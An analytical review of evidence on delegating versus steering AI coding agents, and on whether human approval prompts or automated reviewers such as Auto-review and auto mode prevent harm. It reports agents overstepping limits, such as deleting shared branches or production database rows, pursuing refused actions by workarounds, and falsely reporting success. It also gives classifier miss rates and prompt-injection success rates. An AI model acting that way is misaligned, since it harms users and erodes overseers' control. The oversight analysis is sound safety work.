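The effect of adopting agents may also depend on prior use of AI. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared open-source projects that adopted agents with matched projects that did not. According to a summary by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, output rose sharply where agents were the first AI tool but barely rose where developers already used AI in their editors.

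These studies suggest that agents can raise output, but none compares delegating with steering. A Microsoft engineer counted as an adopter whether they approved every command or left the agent alone for hours. The similarity between Microsoft's 24% and Anthropic's 25% therefore means little, since the first figure is about using an agent at all and the second is about using it without routine approvals. OpenAI's evidence for Symphony is more directly about delegation, but weaker. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report a 500% increase in merged pull requests on "some teams" in the first three weeks, with no comparison group.

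Even a sound estimate of the pull request count would not measure value. A developer can split one change into five, and a faulty change followed by its repair counts twice. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical pull request grew larger, so splitting does not explain the rise there. But bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell how many repaired new AI-written code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites less encouraging data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

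### Tasks without a complete specification

The main objection to delegation is that few real tasks come with a complete specification or a test that captures what the user wants. In meetpateltech's thread, halfcat doubted that most businesses could state the requirements for even a simple database application, and argued that anyone who could remove all the ambiguity would already have built it. adrianN added that the whole point of language models is to work from incomplete instructions.

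The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez develops this objection in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), using Symphony as an example. OpenAI published Symphony as a specification from which users could have an agent build their own version. Gonzalez found that much of the document was effectively code, including lists of database fields, formulas and whole algorithms. The specification was already one-sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. When Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in the language Haskell, the result had several bugs. Even after fixes, the program made no progress on a test task that asked only for a blank repository.

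This attempt counts against the idea that a long, detailed specification is enough by itself, since Gonzalez had to run the program to discover that it did not work. But it was one attempt in a less common language, and a document one-sixth as long as the code could still save a lot of work.

Delegators reply that writing the specification is now the engineer's job. In the thread, replygirl wrote that engineers would "have to actually be good at capturing and interpreting requirements". On Lopopolo's team, people set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the outcomes. Another commenter, sandbags, pointed out that programmers had already tried designing everything in advance, and that the agile movement arose in response to the resulting problems.

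The reply is stronger if the specification does not have to be complete. Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026) argues that total cost is usually lowest with a moderately detailed specification, one with enough structure, examples and automatic checks that reviewers do not have to guess. O'Reilly Radar's *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* recommends describing only the next change and its limits, instead of keeping a permanent copy of the software in prose. This avoids much of the old problem with designing in advance, because the engineer sees the result of each small piece before specifying the next. jaggederest and Russo also work out their plans in conversation with the agent, and let it work alone only once the plan is clear.

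A failed run can show what the specification lacked. Kotliarskyi and colleagues put the loss from such a failure at "near zero", which is too low if someone spends an hour reviewing the result before rejecting it. They also acknowledge that Symphony's users could no longer correct agents mid-run, and that some results completely failed to do what was asked.

Delegation is therefore defensible for a narrower range of tasks than its keenest supporters suggest. *Steering vs Dispatching*, a guide for Codex users, advises delegating when the user knows what "done" looks like and the task can run independently. OpenAI's team similarly gave Symphony most of the routine implementation and kept ambiguous problems for interactive sessions. The engineers usually found those problems the most interesting part of their work.

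## The case for steering an agent while it works

People who prefer steering think that most real work is too ambiguous to hand over completely. They argue that requests leave out most of what users want, that users discover some requirements only when they see a partial result, that early mistakes affect later work, and that users who never follow the work may be unable to maintain it.

### What the request leaves out

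Suppose the owner of a small company asks an agent to add a feature that emails customers whose invoices are overdue. The owner doesn't say how late an invoice must be, how often to send reminders, or that some customers have agreed to longer payment terms, so the agent has to ask or guess.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such gaps matter. It gave agents incomplete client requests for 100 tasks, built from jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the acceptance tests on 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions, 49% when it could first question another model playing the client, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start.

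The 6% probably exaggerates the problem, because agents had to find out details such as how the tests would start the program and what output would pass, and a human client might have accepted other choices. The study is also better evidence for asking early than for steering throughout, because all the questions came before any coding. In the real client conversations behind the tasks, an average of about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged in the first quarter of the conversation.

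However, agents seldom ask questions. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts.

### What the user learns from a partial result

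The agent produces a first list of reminders, and the owner sees that a customer with twelve late invoices would get twelve emails. The owner wants one combined email but had not thought to ask for that before seeing the list.

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in projects they had worked on before. The developers supplied their own knowledge of the project in 49% of prompts that asked for a new change and 65% of those that asked the agent to refine one. Seeing a draft may have reminded them of things they had not thought to mention, or they may have deliberately left the details to the agent at first, as a good manager would.

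Agents do worse and cost more when users add requirements late. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 75 programming tasks in two forms. In one, the agent received every requirement at the start. In the other, a simulated user began with a vague request, inspected the work and revealed the requirements one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of the tasks in the first form and 27% in the second, at more than twice the cost. Roughly a third of the causes of failure were forgotten requirements.

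The simulated user knew every requirement from the start and held most of them back, so this result supports stating known requirements first. A real user may discover a requirement only after seeing a draft, and could not have stated it earlier. It makes sense to give the agent everything already known at the start, and to keep corrections for requirements discovered from the draft.

### How early mistakes spread

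If the agent decides to store one reminder per invoice, it may then build the schedule, the sending log and the settings page around that choice. Switching to combined emails after the first step means changing one database table, but switching at the end means reworking the table and everything built around it. Similarly, according to *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a missing requirement in a new project can affect the architecture and the interfaces that other software relies on, while in an existing project it usually affects one local change.

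In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested whether checking an agent's work along the way saves time compared with a single check at the end. Their 48 participants supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images or played a cooking game, and the researchers planted an error in most runs. Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.5%. They cut it by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. However, none of the tasks involved programming, and the simulated agent redid every step after the error. The experiment therefore measured the effect of checks on the assumption that early mistakes spoil later work.

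Kumar and colleagues offer more direct evidence from programming. Developers who divided an issue into parts and gave the agent one part at a time resolved 83% of their issues, while those who handed over the whole issue at once resolved 38%. However, the developers chose their own approach, the sample was small, and the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind the models of late 2026. One participant handed over whole issues only when they were self-contained. If others did the same, the issues handed over whole were probably easier, which would make the gap more striking.

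Even so, these developers rarely intervened during a turn, stopping the agent early in only 11% of prompts. They mostly reviewed its work after it finished, then asked for changes. The study supports giving an agent small tasks and reviewing each one more than correcting it mid-turn.

### Losing track of one's own code

If the reminders stop going out one night, an owner who followed the agent's work may remember that a scheduler sends them and look there first, while one who only approved the result has to start by learning how the feature works.

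Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced users before designing Hedwig. Twelve named losing their understanding of the code as a leading concern, and 13 named subtle bugs that pass review. In meetpateltech's thread on GPT-5.3-Codex, the commenter ghosty141 argued that an agent asked for three features won't look for one general solution unless told to, so the structure of a large project gets worse over time.

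Some evidence suggests that working in smaller steps keeps developers more involved with the code. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, developers who divided up the work read existing code themselves on 15 of 18 issues, compared with 9 of 15 for the others. But the researchers did not test whether anyone could maintain the result later. Developers who delegate a whole task might also learn more from reading the finished change carefully than from watching commands scroll past, and they can ask the agent to explain the code. Requests for help understanding existing code were the most common specific type in Baumann and colleagues' sessions, at 18% of prompts.

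Baumann and colleagues also report figures that seem to support closer involvement. When agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, a scanning program found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines, against 0.15 when users and agents both contributed. The median cost was also higher, at $2.71 per 100 committed lines against $0.92. But the committed lines include those that users typed themselves, which cost no tokens. The groups also differ in who wrote the code, which is not the same as how closely users followed the agent. Users pushed back about equally often in both groups.

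### The arithmetic of long runs

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets every step of a 50-step job right is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%. If the user checks only at the end and restarts every failed run, the job takes an average of 1/0.605 runs, or about 1.65, which is about 83 steps.

Now suppose a perfect check follows each block of 10 steps, and the agent redoes only the blocks that fail. Each block has about a 90% chance of success (0.99^10), so it takes about 11 steps on average, and the five blocks together take about 55.

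The saving depends heavily on the agent's reliability:

| Success per step | Chance that all 50 steps succeed | Average steps, restarting failed runs | Average steps, checking every 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 650 | 84 |
| 99% | 60% | 83 | 55 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 53 | 51 |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every check is perfect, and that the agent never corrects itself. Real agents often run the tests, notice a failure and fix it, which makes long runs safer than the table indicates. But errors caused by a misunderstanding are not independent. An agent that misread the request the first time may well misread it again after a restart, and the average of 83 steps is then too optimistic.

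Restarting from the beginning also wastes steps. If the user can find the first mistake and have the agent continue from just before it, a task with a single check at the end takes about 63 steps on average instead of 83. With a check every 10 steps, the average falls only from 55 to 53. When the user doesn't have to restart, frequent checks therefore save about 10 steps rather than 28.

### Who should do the checking

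An automatic test after each block could replace the person doing the checking, and it would save the same number of steps while the user slept. In the thread, a commenter called adw argued that the prompt matters less and less, and that "the verification environment you have is what actually matters." Users can also get regular checks by delegating smaller tasks. Another commenter opened 28 small pull requests in a week, merged 26, and closed the ones that went wrong instead of arguing with the agent.

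Human checks, by contrast, take up the user's time. In the 99% example, checking every 10 steps requires about 5.5 checks on average, compared with 1.7 when the user checks only at the end. The extra checks save about 27 steps, so they are worthwhile only if each takes less time than roughly seven steps of the agent's work. If a step takes 10 seconds, the user has about 70 seconds per check, and less if the user's time is worth more than the agent's. This calculation assumes that all checks take equally long, which biases the comparison against shorter blocks. Zhou and colleagues found that the average check took 38% less time when users made several along the way, since each covered fewer steps.

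Checks can also break concentration, although 77% of participants in the same experiment disagreed that intermediate checks had disrupted their flow. But their sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and supervising the agent was their only job. An interruption would disrupt a developer more if they were also writing other code or supervising three more agents.

A person's correction can also be wrong. *SWE-Touch* (2026) inserted incorrect edits into agents' work as if the user had made them, and found that 63.3% of the failed runs still contained the conflicting code at the end. One of the developers Kumar and colleagues observed lost confidence in the agent because it would undo a change whenever told the change was wrong.

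Automatic tests have a different weakness. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests are not independent evidence. The user must still check that the tests express what they meant. An agent that misunderstood the invoice request might write a test confirming that twelve late invoices produce twelve emails, and the test would pass.

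As agents improve, users should need to catch fewer ordinary mistakes. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from real coding sessions and had a simulated user step in when an agent went off course. Stronger agents generally completed more of the work with fewer corrections. The case for steering will therefore depend more and more on information that only the user can provide.

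### What only a person can supply

Some of that information is about preferences, such as whether the reminder emails should sound friendly or firm. Some is about priorities, such as whether to drop the settings page to finish the feature by the end of the month. The owner may also know facts that nobody has written down, such as that the largest customer is disputing a bill and must not receive an automatic reminder.

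Wang and colleagues argue that better agents will not remove the need for steering, because more complex work involves more decisions, and many of these depend on one person's taste or on facts that only one person knows. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, developers succeeded on 14 of the 22 issues where they gave the agent their own knowledge of the project, and on 2 of the 7 where they did not. The groups are too small to show how much the knowledge itself helped.

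In the thread, bcarv asked whether an agent knows what every coworker is doing and how the boss will change priorities next month. IMTDb replied that companies now spend a significant part of their engineering time giving agents this kind of information. That will help with facts somebody has recorded, but not with a decision the boss has not yet made. hyldmo answered that Codex would not have asked about such things anyway. This is also a fair objection to steering, because a user who is watching may not realize that the agent needs to know about the disputed bill.

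### Placing interruptions where they help

An agent could instead ask for input when it is most likely to matter. Wang and colleagues recommend that agents consult the user at "control points", when there are several ways forward or when a choice will constrain later work. The agent would handle smaller actions itself. In the invoice example, it would ask whether to send one email per invoice or one per customer, but it would choose variable names without asking.

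Zhou and colleagues calculate when an agent should ask for a check. Their scheduler uses the estimated reliability of each step, the time a check takes, and the time needed to find an error and redo the work. It chooses the checks that minimize the expected total time. In a five-step example where the first two steps are the least reliable, it places checks after steps 2 and 3 but not after step 4.

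Hedwig, an experimental agent that Shukla and colleagues presented in May 2026, learns from the developer. Most of the developers they surveyed wanted some interruptions but not constant ones, and 11 of the 21 preferred check-ins at key milestones. Hedwig separates strict rules, such as a ban on editing certain files, from softer guidance, such as a preference for reusing existing code. The harness enforces the strict rules, and the model receives the guidance when it is relevant to the task.

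For other actions, a small statistical model estimates whether the developer would want to be asked. It considers 13 features of each proposed action, including the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it concerns security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In a demonstration, Hedwig did one of three things depending on the score:

- Above 0.90, it went ahead and listed the action only in the summary at the end.
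- Between 0.20 and 0.90, it went ahead but marked the action for the developer to look at afterwards.
- Below 0.20, it stopped and asked.

Each response from the developer adjusts the model. Three refusals on a file that defines a public interface make Hedwig more cautious about such changes, while five approvals on a minor helper file make it less likely to ask there again. The developer can also withdraw trust from one part of the project without resetting the rest.

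The evaluation shows that the mechanism works, but no developers took part, so it does not yet show that the mechanism helps anyone. The researchers trained Hedwig on 20 invented decisions from a cautious developer before the comparison in which it caught more of the important changes than Claude Code. When they ran the test after training it on 20 decisions from a permissive developer, Hedwig asked before 4 of the 11 changes instead of 6, but the judging model rated all four check-ins unnecessary, and Claude Code made none.

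Shukla and colleagues accept those extra interruptions because an unreviewed change to a public interface can do more harm than "two seconds of developer time." But a developer needs more than two seconds to return from other work, understand the change and decide. If developers do approve in two seconds, their approvals are weak evidence of what they want. Hedwig takes some account of how carefully the developer reviews each change, but an agent that learns from hasty approvals could still stop asking about changes that nobody has examined.

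## Whether approval prompts prevent harm

A permission prompt prevents harm only if the person answering it refuses dangerous actions. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, people refused about one dangerous command in seven, while an automated reviewer blocked almost nine in ten. Anthropic paid for that test and sells the reviewer, so the result warrants caution. But smaller studies also found people approving many actions they should have refused, though they approved fewer when the prompt explained what the action would do.

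### What happens to a single action

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning unused lines of work on their own computer, and the agent prepares a command that would delete branches from the team's shared server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a similar example, adapted from the company's incident log.

With manual approval, the harness shows the user each command before it runs. If the user refuses, the model may try another approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a developer who had refused several requests from Codex. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

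Codex normally requires manual approval only for requests to leave the sandbox. Users can approve an action once or, as OpenAI (2026) explained in May, approve that type of action for the rest of the session. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that a stricter policy, which prompted for every change even inside the sandbox, disappeared on 20 August.

OpenAI released Auto-review on 23 April 2026. It leaves the sandbox as it was and changes only who answers the requests to leave it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the process works as follows:

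1. The agent works inside the sandbox, where routine actions need no review.
2. To delete branches on the server, the agent needs the network, so it asks to leave the sandbox.
3. The harness sends the request to a second Codex agent with a shortened record of the session. The record includes the user's messages and relevant tool calls with their output, but leaves out the first agent's hidden reasoning.
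4. If the reviewer approves, the command runs. If it refuses, the first agent receives the reasons and an instruction not to seek the same outcome by a workaround. It must find a safer alternative or ask the user.

Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer reviews the request again and can still refuse it if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

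Anthropic previewed auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and Team plans on 14 August. In November, Anthropic described the following order of checks, to which there are a few exceptions:

1. The harness applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. It ignores allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. It allows actions that only read, and most edits to files in the working directory.
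3. A second model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else, including the command to delete the branches.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way.

The classifier first runs a quick check, with instructions to block when in doubt, and reasons at length only about the actions this check flags. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool output, so that neither can lead it to approve an action it should block. As a result, it cannot always check where a detail came from. For example, if the agent looks up a job's number and then cancels that job, the classifier receives the cancellation but not the lookup result.

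After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness prompts the user again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If a script is running unattended, nobody is there to answer the prompt. Early versions of auto mode ended the process at that point, but by November the harness blocked the action and let the agent continue with the rest of its work.

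The two systems therefore leave different gaps. An agent may be able to discard a user's unsaved changes inside the project without leaving the Codex sandbox, in which case Auto-review does not review the action. Auto mode's classifier does review commands that discard such changes, with a default presumption against running them. But neither system reviews a bad edit to a project file, so the user has to find it afterwards.

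### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic reported the test on 7 August, in the post announcing the new default. It recruited the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the dangerous command did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

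| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Auto mode alone stopped 800, and the testers alone stopped 6. Anthropic published these four counts, and the other counts follow by subtraction.

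The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. If either the testers or auto mode could have stopped a command, the number stopped would have risen from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They refused six, so the commands that auto mode missed may have been harder for people to recognize too.

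People's refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely cause, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. The testers who got through that many prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

People probably catch more dangerous commands at work than they did in this test. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, so they had less reason to read the prompts than someone whose own database is at stake. They may also have assumed, correctly, that a paid study would not let them do real damage. But the commands in the test were clearly dangerous, and a deletion that looks like part of the task would probably be harder to catch.

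The test also measured only whether reviewers stopped harmful commands. A reviewer that refused everything would have stopped all 1,053 despite being useless. Anthropic had tested for false alarms separately, but did not report how often people or auto mode refused harmless commands in this study.

These objections make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often working developers catch a dangerous command. They do less to weaken the comparison with auto mode, because people would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match it. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post on *Simon Willison's Weblog* (2026), accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

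### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

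These are shares of flagged sessions only, so they do not show how often either mode leads to harm. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, then out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, it would flag 1,000 manual sessions, 63 with serious harm, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, 72 with serious harm. Auto mode would then be slightly more dangerous overall, despite its lower percentage. The same is true whenever the system flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic did not publish how often it flagged each kind of session.

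The users differed too. Auto mode was still optional in those months, so the people who chose it may have had safer projects or more experience. They may just as easily have given the agent longer jobs with more chances to go wrong, which would make the comparison unfair to auto mode. The field data are consistent with the test but are weaker evidence.

OpenAI has published more about interruptions than about harm. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) illustrates the company's own use of Codex with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three.

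Most of the reduction in this example came from the sandbox, which removed the need for a decision on almost 93% of actions. The exact numbers depend on the work and on how a team sets up its sandbox, but a good sandbox saves a reviewer the same number of decisions whether the reviewer is human or automated.

In a separate sample of requests to leave the sandbox, which users had already approved during OpenAI's internal use in March, Auto-review approved 99.1%. It would therefore rarely have blocked an action that the user had allowed. The figure doesn't measure whether the approvals were right, because if a tired engineer had approved something dangerous, Auto-review would have scored higher by approving it too.

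Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review's safety on artificial cases. It refused 90.3% of those in which an overeager agent went beyond its instructions, for example by sending data somewhere the user had not intended or doing something irreversible. Auto mode scored a similar 89% in Anthropic's test, but the two companies used different cases, so the figures can't be used to rank the products. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security.

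### How often the automated reviewers are wrong

When Anthropic built auto mode, it tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted inside the company. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test from April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found more misses than Anthropic had reported.

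In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked for changes to the pull request, but has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. A careful user would have an advantage over the classifier here, because they know what they meant.

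Anthropic could have reduced the misses by accepting more false alarms. The quick first check missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but wrongly flagged 8.5% of a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees. The slower second check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

With a 0.4% false alarm rate, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming they occur independently. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto had blocks, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing people down. False alarms alone could produce a similar figure, though Anthropic may well be right.

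Anthropic described auto mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise turn off the prompts. It called the change "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action, and advised against using auto mode to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In August it still recommended that users review changes to such infrastructure themselves. The case for the new default therefore depends on how many users were reviewing actions carefully before.

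Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude's auto mode with Codex on resistance to prompt injection, in which material that an agent reads contains hostile instructions. The testers tried 72 scenarios ten times each, using the versions of both products available on 17 July. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

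The results are better evidence about the models than about the reviewers. With no permission checks, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol without checks was 19.03%, and Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The tests used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so they left out protections in the vendors' own browser extensions. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had updated Auto-review shortly before publication and that this could change the results.

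### What a 97% approval rate means

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; an earlier figure was 93%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rate alone isn't enough evidence, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Auto-review approved a larger share of requests than Claude Code's users did, which OpenAI considers a strength.

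People's own accounts are better evidence of inattention. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners after their interviews, and 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

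The same survey suggests that people try to save their attention for the requests that matter. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to deal with too many prompts, but it requires people to notice the unusual request, and Anthropic's testers mostly did not. The respondents were also volunteers describing their own habits, and may have overstated how careful they are.

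Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of permission requests, so they do not approve whatever appears on the screen.

Many plan rejections are probably ordinary edits by people who want a different design, so the difference does not mean that users are 13 times as alert to danger when they read a plan. In Claude Code, rejecting a plan means choosing to keep planning and telling Claude what to change. Users gain more from rejecting a plan, which gets them a better one, than from refusing a routine command, which usually causes a delay. Plans also come up less often, at a point when the user is still thinking about the task.

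A plan can also hide a dangerous detail. If the plan for the branches reads "remove branches that nobody has used since June", the user may approve it without realizing that the agent will delete them from the server, so a person or a program still has to check the commands.

### Whether people are asked about the wrong things

People may approve so many prompts because they cannot supervise an agent, or because the prompts give too little information for anyone to decide well. For example, a prompt may show a command to run the project's setup script without showing what the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 31 of them, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files.

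Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better approval prompts help. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and file name look fine, but the agent built the file from the full invoice records.

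The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt and had each person make 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's rules. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0% of the forbidden actions. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. People approved 24.2% with the last version, which linked the relevant steps and stated the consequence, for example that an attachment came from the full invoice records.

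So poor prompts accounted for a good part of the failure. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, since the last step from 32.5% to 24.2% could be chance in a study of this size. But the typical decision took 33 seconds with the final version, up from 16 with the ordinary prompt. At 100 prompts a day, that is 55 minutes instead of 27. People also approved slightly fewer harmless actions, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

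These volunteers had an easier task than developers do. Half of the requests were bad, the session lasted about 20 minutes, and they had nothing else to do. A developer may see hundreds of harmless prompts before a dangerous one. No study has shown that explanations still work under those conditions, and people may learn to skip the explanations as they learned to skip the commands.

Prompting less often is the obvious way to free up the attention that better prompts need. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending reviewers more actions can make a system less safe, because reviewers tire. This result comes from a mathematical model rather than from observing people, but the decline in Anthropic's test is consistent with it.

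An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that reducing the number of prompts is not enough to make people better at blocking overreach. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. For a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. This group did no better, blocking 53.9%.

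Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The prompts described each action in plain language, and people seem to have decided more by whether they minded the result than by whether they had requested it. That is still a much better record than 13.6%, although the tasks and the people were too different for a direct comparison.

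A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could allow each kind of action, forbid it, or have the assistant ask, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of the seven actions, a smaller share than the people who had set no rules.

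Together, the studies suggest that people are bad at finding a rare dangerous command in a long series of harmless ones. An automated reviewer is probably better for that job, even though it misses some. People are more useful when a prompt tells them what will happen and the decision depends on what they want. Even then, they approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions in the best version that Hossain and colleagues tested.

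Salerno and colleagues propose making refusals more useful by letting users specify in the prompt what they are refusing. A user who refuses a request to read a password file may object only to opening that file, or may want the agent to drop any approach that needs the password. Auto-review gives its agent a general instruction of the second kind after every refusal, but a user who refuses an ordinary prompt may have to give that instruction themselves.

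Having people review finished work instead of individual commands also has limits. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault. They readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident in the result. Many had checked the code, but only in general ways that could not have revealed the fault.

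## How much an agent's results vary

A user who reviews a finished change sees the result of one attempt, and another attempt at the same task might have gone differently. If two agents have the same average success rate, one may fail at the same tasks every time while the other may occasionally fail at any task. The coding agents that researchers ran repeatedly in 2026 fell between these extremes. Changing the harness affected one model's average score far more than chance did. Some serious failures, such as false reports of success, may not show up in an average.

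### Average success and consistent success

Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of their attempts across a large set of tasks. Agent A always solves the same 70% of the tasks and always fails the rest. Agent B has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt, whatever happened in earlier attempts.

Two measures distinguish A from B. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Over four attempts, A scores 70% on both. B fails in all four attempts on 0.3^4 of tasks, or 0.8%, so its pass@4 is about 99%. It succeeds in all four on 0.7^4 of tasks, so its pass^4 is 24%.

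B suits a user who checks results, because they can reject a bad attempt and try again. They will need about 1.4 attempts per task on average. Trying again does not help with the tasks that A cannot do, so the user must change the request, steer the agent or do the work by hand.

However, B's advantage depends on how well the check catches faulty results. If the check passes one faulty result in five, then out of every 100 attempts by B it passes the 70 good results and six of the 30 faulty ones. About 8% of the results that pass are then faulty, and allowing more retries doesn't lower that share.

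A suits a user who does not check the agent's work. On a single unfamiliar task, neither agent is safer, because each fails 30% of the time. But the user can find out which tasks A handles and then run it unsupervised on those. If the task is to update a project's packages every night and A succeeds on the first night, it will succeed on the others. B has about a 76% chance of failing at least once in four nights.

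### Repeated runs of the same tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open-weight models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with automated tests. They used two settings for how randomly each model picks its words and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

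To estimate the two measures from ten runs, the researchers considered every possible group of k runs. For example, there are 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten. If an agent solved a task in eight of the ten, then all five runs are successes in 56 of those groups, or 22%, and every group contains at least one success. Averaging over the 500 tasks gave these results for two of the agents:

| Model and harness | Average success | At least once in five tries | All five tries |
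|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
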